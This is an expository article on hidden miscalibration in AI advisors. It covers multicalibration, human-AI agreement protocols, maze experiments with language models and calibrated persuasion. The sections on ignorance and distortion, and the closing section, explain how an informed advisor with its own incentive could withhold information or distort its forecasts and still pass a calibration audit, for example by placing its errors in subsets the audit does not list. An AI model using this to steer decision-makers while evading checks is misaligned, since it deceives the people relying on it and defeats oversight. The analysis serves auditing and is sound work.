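# Hidden miscalibration in AI advisors that pass calibration checks

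## What a calibration check shows and what it leaves open

Probability forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on sixty of them, those forecasts are calibrated. The idea comes from statistics and weather forecasting, and it suits machine-learning systems because people can test it without seeing inside the system. A person who relies on an AI advisor for, say, the risk that a patient will suffer a complication can save the advisor's forecasts, wait for the outcomes and compare the two.

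A calibration check compares average forecasts with average outcomes over a chosen set of cases. The averages can agree on the whole set while the forecasts run too high in one part of it and too low in another. Hidden miscalibration means that forecasts are right on average on every set anyone checked, but wrong on average on other sets that lie within the checked ones or partly overlap them. This matters for a single doctor with a spreadsheet. It also matters for agreement protocols, in which a human and an AI take turns giving forecasts until they are close. These protocols rely on a related property called conversation calibration.

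### Bias, calibration and two stricter conditions

A forecast, p, is the probability the advisor states for an outcome in one case. The outcome, y, is 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it doesn't. An event is a set of cases that a rule picks out, such as "the forecast was 30% and the patient is over 60". (The word invites confusion with the medical event itself, which here is always "the outcome".) The bias on an event A is

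bias(A) = E[1(A)(p − y)] / P(A)

where E[·] is the average over all cases, 1(A) equals 1 for cases in A and 0 for the rest, and P(A) is the share of cases that fall in A. In words, it is the average forecast in A minus the average outcome in A. A positive bias means the advisor overstated the risk.

Calibration is zero bias on every event of the form "the forecast was v":

E[1(p = v)(p − y)] = 0 for every forecast value v.

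When an advisor is calibrated, the outcome happened in 30% of the cases where it said 30%, and likewise for every other number it used. Calibration describes averages over groups of cases, not individual cases. Gopalan and Hu (2025) note in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that two calibrated forecasters can give 60% and 30% for rain on the same day without contradiction, since each number is an average over a different set of days.

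Nothing in that formula refers to who the cases are. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed two conditions that do. The weaker one now goes by the name multiaccuracy. Fix a class G of groups, which may overlap, and require

E[1(g)(p − y)] = 0 for every group g in G.

The average forecast is right for men, for women, for smokers, for whatever else is in G, without separating cases by the number the advisor gave. Multicalibration does separate them:

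E[1(g)1(p = v)(p − y)] = 0 for every group g in G and every value v.

Among the smokers who got a forecast of 30%, 30% had the outcome.

Two toy cases from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that calibration and multiaccuracy are different requirements. In the first, everyone in a group has a true probability of one half, and the predictor assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. The average prediction for the group is exactly right, but calibration fails badly because the true rate is one half among both those assigned 1 and those assigned 0. In the second, half the group has a true probability of 1 and the other half 0, and the predictor assigns one half to everyone. The predictor is calibrated, but multiaccuracy fails if G, the collection of groups being checked, includes either half.

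An advisor can satisfy both calibration and multiaccuracy without being multicalibrated. Take two groups of equal size, and suppose the advisor says 20% for half of each group and 60% for the other half. The true rates for those halves are 30% and 50% in group A, and 10% and 70% in group B. Pooled across groups, the forecasts of 20% and 60% are each exactly right, and so is each group's average of 40%. Yet for members of A, the 20% forecast is 10 points too low. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, study this in-between condition, partly because it is easier to learn from data and suffices for many of the uses people had found for multicalibration. Multicalibration error is an upper bound on both multiaccuracy error and calibration error, provided "everyone" is one of the groups (*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, 2025).

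The bias in real forecasts is never exactly zero, so a check needs a tolerance, the largest bias that still counts as a pass. What a pass means depends on how the tolerance is defined. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, put a limit α on E[1(g)(p − y)] without dividing by the size of the group. With α at 0.01, a group that makes up 5% of cases can have a bias of 20 points and still pass. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues divide by size because, if errors counted only in proportion to the whole population, a predictor could spread its forecasts over many distinct values, each covering a handful of people, and be wrong on all of them without exceeding the limit.

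Expected calibration error, a common summary figure, can similarly miss large errors that affect few patients. It is E|E[y − p | p]|, the average size of the bias across forecast values, weighted by how often the advisor uses each value. Suppose the advisor is exact except for one patient in a hundred, to whom it gives 90% when the true rate is 40%. The expected calibration error is then half a percentage point. Gopalan and Hu describe the same problem for a group: a disease-risk predictor is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a particular medical history, who are too few to change the overall result much.

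### Four thousand patients

Small groups and loose tolerances are not the whole problem, though. The following example has large groups and a tolerance of zero.

A doctor sees 4,000 patients, 1,000 in each of four groups defined by age and sex. Without treatment, 10% of young men, 50% of young women, 50% of older men and 10% of older women have an adverse outcome. The advisor predicts a 30% risk for every patient. The doctor treats anyone whose risk is 40% or more.

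| Event | Patients | Forecast | True rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4,000 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Men | 2,000 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Women | 2,000 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Young | 2,000 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Older | 2,000 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Young men | 1,000 | 30% | 10% | +20 points |
| Young women | 1,000 | 30% | 50% | −20 points |
| Older men | 1,000 | 30% | 50% | −20 points |
| Older women | 1,000 | 30% | 10% | +20 points |

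An auditor who checks men, women, the young and the old finds no bias. The forecast passes calibration, and it passes multiaccuracy on the four groups. It also passes multicalibration, the strictest of the three conditions, which adds nothing here because "women with a forecast of 30%" is the same set as "women". Adding young women to the list of groups would be enough to expose the bias. When the four group averages are exact and the cells are equal in size, the biases in the cells must be +b, −b, −b and +b for some number b, so the bias for young women determines the other three.

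The doctor, meanwhile, treats nobody. Two thousand patients have a risk above the treatment threshold, and they suffer 1,000 of the 1,200 adverse outcomes.

Passing the check still has value. Gopalan and Hu point out that someone who decides on a calibrated forecast alone can do no better than to act as if it were the true probability. If this doctor has only the "30%" forecast and the treatment threshold is 40%, the right choice is to treat no one, and any other rule that uses only the forecast does worse. The loss comes from what the forecast leaves out, and a doctor who also looked at age and sex, and had outcome data for the combinations, would see it at once. A forecast can be calibrated and carry almost no information, as in the extreme case of an advisor that always gives the population average.

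This pattern is already known. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a classifier that gives a positive label only to black men and white women. It labels half of all men, half of all women, half of black people and half of white people positive, but within each combination of race and sex it labels either everyone positive or no one. The paper is about equal treatment by a yes-or-no classifier, not calibration. Its authors also report that ordinary learning methods, applied to real data, produced similar violations on subgroups. The pattern is therefore not only a constructed example, though their experiments don't show how often it occurs in probability forecasts.

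### How far a hidden subset can stray

The error of 20 points is not the worst the checks would let through. To find the limit, take all cases with forecast v and suppose calibration holds on them exactly. Some subset makes up a share s of these cases and has true rate r. The remaining cases have rate q. The two must average out to v:

v = s·r + (1 − s)·q, and so r = (v − (1 − s)·q) / s.

Calibration puts no restriction on q beyond its being a rate, somewhere between 0 and 1. Setting q = 1 gives the lowest possible r, which is (v − 1 + s)/s. Setting q = 0 gives the highest, v/s. Since r is a rate as well, it can't leave the interval from 0 to 1 either, and the result is

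max(0, (v − 1 + s)/s) ≤ r ≤ min(1, v/s).

Political scientists have used these bounds for decades, for example when they know a precinct's vote total and racial make-up but not how each racial group voted. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018) traces the bounds to a 1953 paper by Duncan and Davis. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) states that they are sharp, meaning that each value in the range is true of some population that matches the aggregate figures, so no analysis of the same averages can narrow the range.

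With v = 0.3 and s = 0.3 the lower expression is negative and the upper one equals 1, so r can be anything from 0 to 1. Counting heads makes this plain. Among 1,000 patients with a forecast of 30%, 300 have the adverse outcome. A subset of 300 patients could consist of exactly those people, or of none of them. For a forecast of 30%, the range shrinks slowly as the subset grows:

| Subset's share of the cases | Lowest possible true rate | Highest possible true rate |
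|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 60% |
| 70% | 0% | 43% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 22% | 33% |

When an advisor is calibrated at a forecast of v, the true rate in a subset of those cases can still be anything from 0% to 100% if the subset's share is no larger than v and no larger than 1 − v. For uncommon outcomes, the largest possible absolute error is smaller, but the largest possible relative error is not. With a forecast of 2%, a subset that makes up a tenth of the cases can have a true rate of 20%, ten times the forecast.

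The formula also shows how much each extra audited event narrows the range of possible rates. Young women are a quarter of the 4,000 patients, so overall calibration leaves their rate anywhere between 0% and 100%. Adding a check on women, half of whom are young, narrows the range to between 0% and 60%. Adding checks on men, the young and the old doesn't narrow it further, because a population with rates of 0%, 60%, 60% and 0% in the four cells passes all of them. Allowing a tolerance widens the range by more than the tolerance itself. If the check on women accepts a bias of up to 5 points, the true average for women could be 35%, and the top of the range for young women rises from 60% to 70%.

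Outside knowledge can narrow the range where more averages cannot. Suppose clinicians are confident, from other studies, that young women face at least the risk older women do. Then the rate for young women lies between 30% and 60%, so the advisor's 30% may be too low but not too high. Elzayn and colleagues develop this style of reasoning for US vaccination data by county. They assumed that differences between party supporters within a county run in the same direction as differences across counties. Their bounds on the partisan gap were about 67% narrower than the assumption-free bounds, which could not rule out a gap of zero. On the data sets that met their selection rules, Jiang and colleagues used a regression assumption instead to cut the width by about 45% on average, and the narrower bounds still contained the true value more than 97% of the time. That is encouraging, but the extra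 precision comes from an assumption that the aggregate figures alone can't confirm.

### Why a subset goes unchecked

A group most often goes unchecked because nobody listed it. Sometimes nobody could have, because the auditor doesn't know that certain attributes exist. Kearns and colleagues allow for this case, which could arise with consumer data that a credit-scoring company has bought. More often, the auditor knows the attributes but there are too many combinations to list, since d yes-or-no attributes make 2^d of them.

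Checking every possible subset would not solve the problem, because some subsets can be defined only after the outcomes are known. Kearns and colleagues observe that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassified, if someone defines that set after the fact. For the patients, the equivalent set is "everyone who went on to have the adverse outcome". All of them had the outcome, so even an advisor that stated each patient's true risk would show a large bias on them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain in a city on each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The mayor complains that the forecast was far too high on the two sunny days, but nobody could have told those days from the others beforehand. An event class therefore has to consist of rules that one can apply before the outcome is known. Any such class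 that is small enough to check leaves out some subsets.

A subset can also be on the list but be too rare to test. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide the 4,000 patients into 1,024 cells, with an average of about four patients in each. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) describes this as a loss of the statistical power that had made group averages attractive. Formal definitions can exempt small subsets. One version of multicalibration in Hébert-Johnson and colleagues skips any combination of group and forecast value that falls below a set fraction of the group, which is 1% when both precision parameters are 0.1. Errors in small subsets can be severe. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Online Multivalid Learning*, consider prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. A method can meet that standard overall and still miss for every member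 of a group that makes up less than 5% of the population.

Finally, the outcomes in a subset may never be observed. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues mention a community whose members received few loans in the past, so they have little repayment history. Similarly, if a doctor treats every patient whose forecast is 40% or higher, nobody learns how those patients would have fared untreated, so the forecasts that changed a decision can't be checked. A longer list of subsets can include one that nobody had thought of, and data on more patients of the same kind can make a rare subset testable, but neither reveals outcomes that the decision itself prevented.

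### Ignorance and distortion

An advisor whose data never showed how age and sex combine would forecast 30% for all 4,000 patients in good faith, because that is the best single number available. An advisor that had learned all four rates might also forecast 30%, to keep the doctor from treating young women and older men. The two sets of records would have the same forecast and outcome for every patient, so no calibration check on those records can distinguish the advisors.

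Kim and colleagues' method assumes nothing about where a predictor came from. The predictor may have picked up its biases from training data with too few members of some group, or an adversary may have chosen it to be wrong about a protected group while looking accurate overall. Bias can also come from neglect, without anyone intending it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender's algorithm that focuses on where the profits are and gives everyone in a poorer community the same low probability of repaying. If that number is the community's true average, the forecast is calibrated there, but the members who would have repaid still don't get loans.

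An audit of young women finds the same 20-point error whether the advisor is ignorant or distorting on purpose, but the motive affects how much an auditor can infer from a pass. An ignorant advisor's mistakes fall where its data were thin or its inputs crude, regardless of what the auditor listed, so a pass on a varied list is some evidence about the subsets left off it. An advisor that distorts on purpose and knows the list can confine its errors to subsets the list doesn't cover. A pass by such an advisor is evidence only about the listed events and, within the limits of the range formula, about subsets that make up most of a listed event.

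## Which events an agreement protocol checks

An agreement protocol has its own event class. Its designers chose the events they needed to prove that two parties who keep exchanging forecasts soon end up with similar ones, and they weren't trying to find subsets where miscalibration is hidden.

The idea that an exchange of estimates ends in agreement goes back to a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann about two ideal Bayesian reasoners. They start from the same correct probabilities (the prior), receive different evidence and update by the rules of probability. Aumann proved that if their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, then the estimates must be equal. In 2005 Scott Aaronson showed that if such reasoners take turns stating their estimates, then with probability 1 − δ they are within ε of each other after on the order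 of 1/(ε²δ) messages, however complicated the prior. Both results assume perfect updating from a correct prior, which is infeasible for most real problems. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) keeps Aaronson's speed but requires only a form of calibration that software can maintain.

### One case, round by round

Cases arrive one at a time, and the AI and the human each have their own information about them. A doctor may notice how a patient reacts to touch, which is hard to turn into an input for a model, while the model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will meet. The two take turns communicating, the AI in odd rounds and the human in even ones.

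1. The AI states a forecast.
2. The human, having heard it, states a forecast. If the two differ by less than ε, the conversation ends and the latest forecast stands.
3. Otherwise the AI states a new forecast, which it may base on everything said so far and on all earlier cases. The same test applies, and the turns continue until two consecutive forecasts are close.

Then both parties learn the outcome, and the next case arrives.

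Suppose young men at a clinic have a 10% risk, being older adds 20 points, and being a woman adds another 20. Age and sex combine differently here than they did for the 4,000 patients above. The four age-and-sex groups are the same size. The AI sees only age, the doctor sees only sex, and ε is 5 points.

| Patients | AI, round 1 | Doctor, round 2 | AI, round 3 | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
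| Young women | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Older men | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Older women | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The AI first forecasts the average rate for the patient's age group. The doctor knows from past cases that when the AI forecasts 20%, the rate is 10% for men and 30% for women, and replies with the rate for the patient's sex. This differs from the AI's forecast by 10 points, so the conversation continues. The AI's records show that the doctor's replies are accurate, so in round 3 the AI repeats the doctor's number and they agree. The final forecasts equal the true rates, although neither party told the other a patient's age or sex.

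### The events on the list

The condition behind this result is conversation calibration. Let p be the speaker's forecast in round k, and let q be the forecast the other party gave in round k − 1. Conversation calibration requires

E[1(round k took place) 1(p = v) 1(q = w) (p − y)] = 0

for every round k and every pair of values v and w. The AI has to satisfy it in odd rounds and the human in even rounds. In the clinic, if the AI has stated 20% and the doctor replies 30%, then 30% of the patients with that pair of forecasts must have the outcome. This is cross-calibration, applied to each pair of consecutive forecasts.

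The full definition is a little looser. Collina and colleagues sort q into buckets of equal width, because the other party might use so many different values that each would have too few cases. They also measure the error leniently, by the total amount the forecasts would have to shift to be perfectly calibrated.

In a second version, the parties name actions instead of forecasts. The human has a list A of actions, such as treatments and tests, and a utility for each combination of action and outcome. Each party names the action that is best according to its own forecast. They agree when each judges the other's action to be within ε of the best one in utility. The matching condition, conversation decision calibration, requires zero bias on the events defined by pairs of recommended actions.

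| What the parties exchange | Each event in the class | Events per round |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Round k took place, the speaker's forecast was v, and the other party's forecast in round k − 1 was in bucket i | Possible forecasts × buckets |
| Actions | Round k took place, the speaker recommended a, and the other party recommended a′ in round k − 1 | Square of the number of actions |

Ten possible forecasts and ten buckets give 100 events per round. With actions, there are |A|² events, so there are four for a doctor who chooses only between treating and not treating.

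Neither version defines its events by the features of the case, so age and sex affect the check only when they change a stated forecast. Two patients who receive the same pair of forecasts in a round fall into the same event for that round, however else they differ. In round 2 at the clinic, each pair of forecasts happens to belong to only one group of patients. But in round 3, the young women and the older men both have the pair "30%, then 30%", so the check pools them.

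The class is narrow in other ways too. It excludes events that depend on anything before the previous round, whereas an ideal Bayesian's forecast would be unbiased given the whole conversation. With more than two parties, the definition splits a speaker's forecasts by one other party's forecasts at a time rather than by everyone's jointly, because the number of joint combinations grows exponentially with the number of parties.

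The protocol checks the opening forecast least, because there is no earlier forecast to group cases by. Collina and colleagues give an algorithm that turns any existing model into a conversation-calibrated one, and in round 1 it passes on the model's forecast uncorrected. From round 3 onwards, it runs a separate forecasting routine for each combination of round and bucket. Each routine uses only the outcomes of earlier cases in that combination, not the patient's features. The human's reply provides some indirect check on the opening forecast. If the reply is calibrated and within ε of the opening forecast, then on those cases the opening forecast is off by less than ε on average.

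### Why the parties end up close

If two conversation-calibrated parties exchange forecasts, they come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of cases. If they exchange actions instead, the limit is about 1/(εδ). With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limits are 1,000 rounds for forecasts and 100 for actions. These are worst-case limits, and the clinic needed three rounds. With a finite number of cases, calibration holds only approximately, and Collina and colleagues give a limit of 2/(ε²δ) rounds. Their algorithm needs on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases to reach that limit, which is a billion for the same ε and δ, ignoring constant factors.

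The proof rests on an identity about squared error. For any forecast q, reply p and outcome y,

(q − y)² = (q − p)² + 2(q − p)(p − y) + (p − y)².

Now average over the cases in one event, where p = v and q = w. On those cases q − p is a fixed number, and conversation calibration makes the average of p − y zero, so the middle term vanishes. Averaging over all the events in the round then gives

E[(q − y)²] − E[(p − y)²] = E[(q − p)²].

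A cross-calibrated reply lowers the mean squared error by exactly the mean squared gap between the two forecasts. In the clinic, the AI's opening forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.20 and the doctor's replies 0.19. The difference, 0.01, is the square of the 10-point gap.

Suppose that after some round more than a fraction δ of all cases still lack agreement. The gap in each of these cases was at least ε, so the mean squared error fell by at least ε²δ in that round. The error started no higher than 1 and can't go below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds.

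When the parties exchange actions, utility replaces squared error. Within an event that fixes both actions, the speaker's average forecast equals the average outcome, so the speaker correctly estimates how much better its own action does on average than the other party's. A disagreement of more than ε then adds at least ε to the utility, while a gap in forecasts removes only ε² from the squared error, so the limit for actions is lower.

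Both arguments work by counting disagreements. When p equals q, the identity reduces to 0 = 0 and doesn't show whether the shared forecast is good. The accuracy guarantee is also relative. Up to small errors from finite data, the final forecasts are on average at least as accurate as each party's first forecasts, so the guarantee holds even if both parties happen to start with the same poor forecast.

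The guarantee also depends on the doctor being conversation-calibrated, which remains an assumption, although software can keep the AI conversation-calibrated with any partner.

### Agreement on 30%

In the earlier example of 4,000 patients, young men and older women have a risk of 10%, and young women and older men have a risk of 50%. Here, the AI sees age and the doctor sees sex.

The outcome rate averages 30% in both age groups and both sexes, so the AI states 30% for everyone. The doctor learns nothing from this and also replies 30%, so they agree in round 2 on every patient. The only event that contains any patients is "30%, then 30%". It contains all 4,000, and 30% of them have the outcome, so every check passes with zero bias.

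Neither party has made a mistake. Even if both knew all four true rates, and knew that the other knew them, they would still say 30%, because the AI's forecast doesn't reveal the patient's age and the doctor's doesn't reveal the sex. More rounds wouldn't help, since each would repeat the same number. One question about the patient's age would give the doctor both attributes, but the protocol doesn't allow it. The shared forecast has a mean squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.17 for a forecast based on both attributes.

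An AI that saw both attributes and still stated 30% would leave the same transcript, so the protocol is no better than a plain calibration check at distinguishing an ignorant advisor from a withholding one. The doctor passes too. Collina and colleagues prove that a Bayesian who knows the other party's method stays conversation-calibrated up to sampling error, whatever that method is. All the assumptions of the agreement theorem hold, and so does the accuracy guarantee, which compares the final forecast with what the AI first stated, not with what it could have stated.

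People can agree on an estimate without pooling their information. The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis made this point in 1982, in a paper that also showed that Bayesians who exchange estimates agree after finitely many rounds if the number of possible states is finite. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, illustrate agreement without pooling with a parity example. Alice and Bob each see the result of one fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if the two results differ. Neither flip alone helps predict the outcome, so both say 50% and agree at once, though together they could predict it with certainty. The 4,000 patients are a noisy version of this example. If young and male are each coded as 0, and older and female as 1, the risk is 10% when the two codes match and 50% when they differ.

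Two perfect Bayesians agree too early only when the averages tie exactly, but two parties who are merely calibrated can do so in almost any population. Suppose the averages were 31% for young patients and 29% for older ones. A doctor who knew all the rates could infer the patient's age from the AI's forecast, combine it with the sex and reply with something near 10% or 50%. Conversation calibration doesn't require anyone to reason that well. A doctor who simply repeats the AI's forecast passes every check as long as the AI is calibrated, because the pair "31%, then 31%" picks out the same patients as the AI's 31% alone. The same is true in the clinic where the risks add up. If the doctor there repeats the AI's 20% and 40%, the two agree in round 2 with no bias on any event, and the doctor's knowledge of the patient's sex goes unused.

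### A requirement that uses the speaker's features

*Collaborative Prediction* tries to close this gap, starting from the point that the 2024 theorems don't address the pooling of information. Earlier work had found conditions under which agreement between Bayesians does pool what they know, but those conditions restrict the prior. The 2025 paper instead requires more of the speakers.

Choose a class H of rules, each of which turns the speaker's own features x into a forecast h(x). H might contain all linear rules with coefficients up to some size. A speaker has no conversation swap regret if, in every round and for every pair of values v and w,

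E[1(p = v) 1(q = w) (p − y)²] ≤ E[1(p = v) 1(q = w) (h(x) − y)²] for every rule h in H.

The events are the same as before, but the test within each event is harder. Conversation calibration requires the average forecast to be right. The new condition requires that no rule in H, applied to information the speaker already has, would have predicted those cases better. If H includes the constant rules, the new condition implies the old one, because if the true rate in the event differed from v, the constant rule that predicts the true rate would have a smaller error.

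This detects a doctor who echoes the AI. Patients with the pair of estimates "20%, then 20%" include young men, whose rate is 10%, and young women, whose rate is 30%. The rule "10% for men, 30% for women" therefore predicts their outcomes better than a flat 20%.

Collina and colleagues add a weak learning condition to turn this into a guarantee about pooled information. The condition involves three classes of rules: one using the first party's features, one using the second party's, and a joint class using both. It requires that, for every possible population, if some joint rule has a lower squared error than the best constant forecast, then some rule in one of the two single-party classes does too. The single-party rule may be only slightly better than the constant, even if the joint rule is far better.

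Under these two conditions, the average squared error of the final forecasts is, in the limit of many cases, no higher than that of the best joint rule, provided that the conversations are also allowed to grow longer, but more slowly than the number of cases. Once the parties nearly agree, there is one set of forecasts that practically no rule in either party's class can improve. If some joint rule beat the forecast v on the cases where v was given, then by weak learning some single-party rule would beat v on those cases too, which contradicts the absence of swap regret. So no joint rule beats the forecasts on any of these sets of cases, and therefore none beats them overall.

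Linear rules satisfy the weak learning condition, so two parties who never show each other their features can do as well as the best linear rule on all the features together. They need to converse to do this, because combining their separate forecasts with a formula is not always enough. In one of the paper's examples, the best predictors for each party and for the pooled features are all linear, yet no such formula matches the pooled predictor.

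Parity violates the weak learning condition if the joint class contains the parity rule, which predicts the outcome with an error of 0, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. The outcome has a rate of one half whichever result Alice sees, so every rule based on her flip alone has an error of at least 0.25, and the same is true for Bob. Adding rules to the single-party classes can't change that. For the 4,000 patients, a rule that uses age and sex together has an error of 0.17, while the best rule that uses only one of them has an error of 0.21, no better than always predicting 30%.

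If the joint class contains only linear rules in age and sex, the condition holds and the theorem applies to these patients, but it guarantees very little. The best linear rule also gives everyone 30%, because it has no term for the combination of age and sex.

The table compares four transcripts. Unless it says otherwise, H contains every rule based on the speaker's own features.

| Transcript | Conversation calibration | No conversation swap regret |
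|---|---|---|
| Added risks, doctor repeats the AI's 20% or 40% | Pass | Fail |
| Added risks, three-round exchange | Pass | Pass |
| 4,000 patients, AI sees age, doctor sees sex, both state 30% | Pass | Pass |
| 4,000 patients, AI sees age and sex, both state 30% | Pass | Fail if the AI's class has rules that combine age and sex, otherwise pass |

The last row matters most to someone checking an advisor. The stronger requirement can expose withheld information, but only if the checker knows which inputs the AI receives, has them on record for each case and chooses a class rich enough to use them in combination. A checker who believes the AI sees only age, and builds the class from age alone, finds nothing wrong. The paper also proves that the weak learning condition is necessary for this kind of argument. Whenever the condition fails, there is a population and a set of forecasts that leave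 neither party with swap regret but still do worse than some joint rule.

### Forecasts and actions between language models

Exchanging actions needs fewer events and has the lower limit on rounds, so a designer may be tempted to choose it. It can also end the conversation before much information has passed. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show this with three coin flips b₁, b₂ and b₃, each worth +1 or −1. One party sees the first and third, the other sees the second. The probability that action 1 is correct (otherwise action 0 is) equals

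0.5 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃.

If the parties exchange forecasts, the first one states 70% or 30%, which reveals b₁. This works because b₁ shifts the probability by itself, unlike age among the 4,000 patients. The second party then adds what b₂ contributes, the first adds b₃, and after three rounds the forecast is as good as if they had pooled everything. If they exchange actions, the first party names the action that b₁ favours. The second party names the same action, because b₂ shifts the probability by only 0.15 and can't reverse the 0.20 shift from b₁. They agree at once, and no further information passes between them. In a quarter of cases, the pooled information would have favoured the other action.

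To test whether this carries over to language models, Shi and colleagues ran a cooperative maze task that Tim Davidson and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each maze is a 6-by-6 grid with one correct path from the top left corner to the bottom right. Two agents each see a random half of the cells, and together their maps show the whole maze. Before each move, they exchange messages for four rounds. Each message is either a proposed move or a probability for each of the four directions. A single wrong move loses the maze.

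The first experiments used small networks trained on the mazes. Their success rate rose from round to round when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged moves. The researchers then distorted the probabilities by scaling the confidence up or down and by pulling each forecast towards the one the other agent had just given, to imitate sycophancy. With both distortions in place, performance collapsed. A correction based on both the agent's own forecast and the other agent's previous one recovered nearly all of the loss. A correction based on the agent's own forecast alone recovered a substantial part when only the confidence was off, but its remaining errors built up over the rounds. This is decent evidence that splitting by the other party's forecast helps correct errors that plain calibration can't.

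In the second set of experiments, Shi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini) on 30 mazes each, with 10 attempts per maze. Stating probabilities worked slightly better than naming a move for GPT-4.1-mini, and about as well or worse for the other three. They then fitted a small network on 100 other mazes to correct each stated forecast, given the other agent's previous one. The correction at least doubled the mean success rate after four rounds for all four models, compared with the raw probabilities, and reduced the measured calibration error.

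Some of that gain comes from correcting forecasts that favor up or left. Those forecasts are usually wrong because the path runs from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tested a crude substitute for the fitted correction that replaced a model's forecast with 50% down and 50% right whenever its top choice was up or left. This rule did about as well as the fitted correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5 after several rounds. The doubling therefore doesn't by itself show that the agents used finely calibrated probabilities, and for GPT-5.4-nano most of it probably came from no longer favoring up or left.

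The calibration figures also call for some care because they come from only a few hundred moves across thirty mazes. The error measure sorts each agent's four probabilities into ten bins apiece, then computes an error for every combination of the two agents' bins. Many combinations probably hold just one or two moves, so their measured error mixes bias with chance.

Putting more information in the messages didn't help either. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes when they shared their full written responses, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it worked alone with the whole map. Even with corrected probabilities, the language models did far worse than the small networks trained on the task. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' lack of practice with such mazes and partly to their difficulty reasoning about the probabilities they receive. A third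 reason is that the correction uses only the stated forecasts, not the maze, so it can't add any information about the right move that the forecasts lack.

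## How far an informed advisor can distort its advice and still pass

An advisor that knows every patient's true risk can pass a calibration check by reporting it. Other forecasts also pass, and an advisor that has an incentive to steer the doctor, for example because its developer earns money from each treatment, can choose among them. How far it can distort its forecasts depends on the events in the check. For calibration by forecast value, the exact limit is known.

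### Which forecasts pass

In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, first presented in 2024, Jain and Perchet (2026) study an expert who forecasts a long series of cases for a decision-maker. In each case, the expert knows the true probability and states a forecast. The decision-maker then acts, and both learn the outcome.

The decision-maker has no model of how outcomes arise or what the expert wants, and computes the expected calibration error only from records of past forecasts and outcomes. If the error is within a tolerance, the decision-maker treats the next forecast as accurate and picks the best action for it. Otherwise, the decision-maker ignores the forecast and the expert incurs a penalty. The tolerance shrinks towards zero as the records grow, but slowly enough that an honest expert rarely fails by chance.

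In the paper's example, each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 80%. An honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. The paper compares three sets of forecasts over the same ten days, using a tolerance of 0.1.

| Forecasts | Rain on the five days with the higher forecast | Rain on the five days with the lower forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
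| 80% or 20% (honest) | 4 days | 1 day | Pass |
| 60% or 40% | 3 days | 2 days | Pass |
| 100% or 0% | 4 days | 1 day | Fail |

The forecaster can keep passing with forecasts of 60% and 40% by mixing the two kinds of day. After rain, she says 60% two times out of three and 40% otherwise. After a dry day, she says 40% two times out of three and 60% otherwise. Two thirds of the days with a 60% forecast then have a true chance of rain of 80%, and one third have a true chance of 20%, which averages to 60%. Each forecast matches the average chance of rain on the days she gives it, but she knew more about each day than she said.

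The same construction works for any number of true probabilities. Suppose the true probability is pᵢ in a share λᵢ of cases, and the advisor gives the forecast fⱼ to a fraction Gᵢⱼ of those cases. The forecast fⱼ then appears in a share νⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢGᵢⱼ of all cases, and it is calibrated if

fⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢGᵢⱼpᵢ / νⱼ.

The right-hand side is the average true probability among the cases that received forecast fⱼ. Forecasts built this way are a mean-preserving contraction of the true probabilities, which means they have the same average and are no more spread out.

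Jain and Perchet prove that if the process behind the outcomes keeps the same statistical pattern over time, the forecasts that pass in the long run are exactly these contractions. If a forecast passes, the outcomes that follow it match it on average, so the true probabilities behind those outcomes must also average to it. Conversely, an advisor can produce any contraction with finitely many values by choosing the fractions Gᵢⱼ and drawing each forecast at random according to those fractions.

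So an informed advisor can merge cases and still pass, but it can't make its forecasts more extreme than the true chances. The forecaster who said 100% failed because no mix of days with 80% and 20% chances can average 100%.

### What the advisor can gain

The result connects calibration to a branch of economics called Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In a persuasion problem, a sender commits in advance to a rule for turning what it learns into messages. The receiver knows the rule and responds in its own interest. The commitment makes the messages believable, even though the sender designed the rule to suit itself.

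Jain and Perchet show that an informed expert under a calibration test can earn exactly as much as such a sender. If u(f) is the expert's average payoff when the decision-maker acts on a forecast of f, then the best long-run payoff is

max E_Q[u(f)], taken over every mean-preserving contraction Q of the true probabilities.

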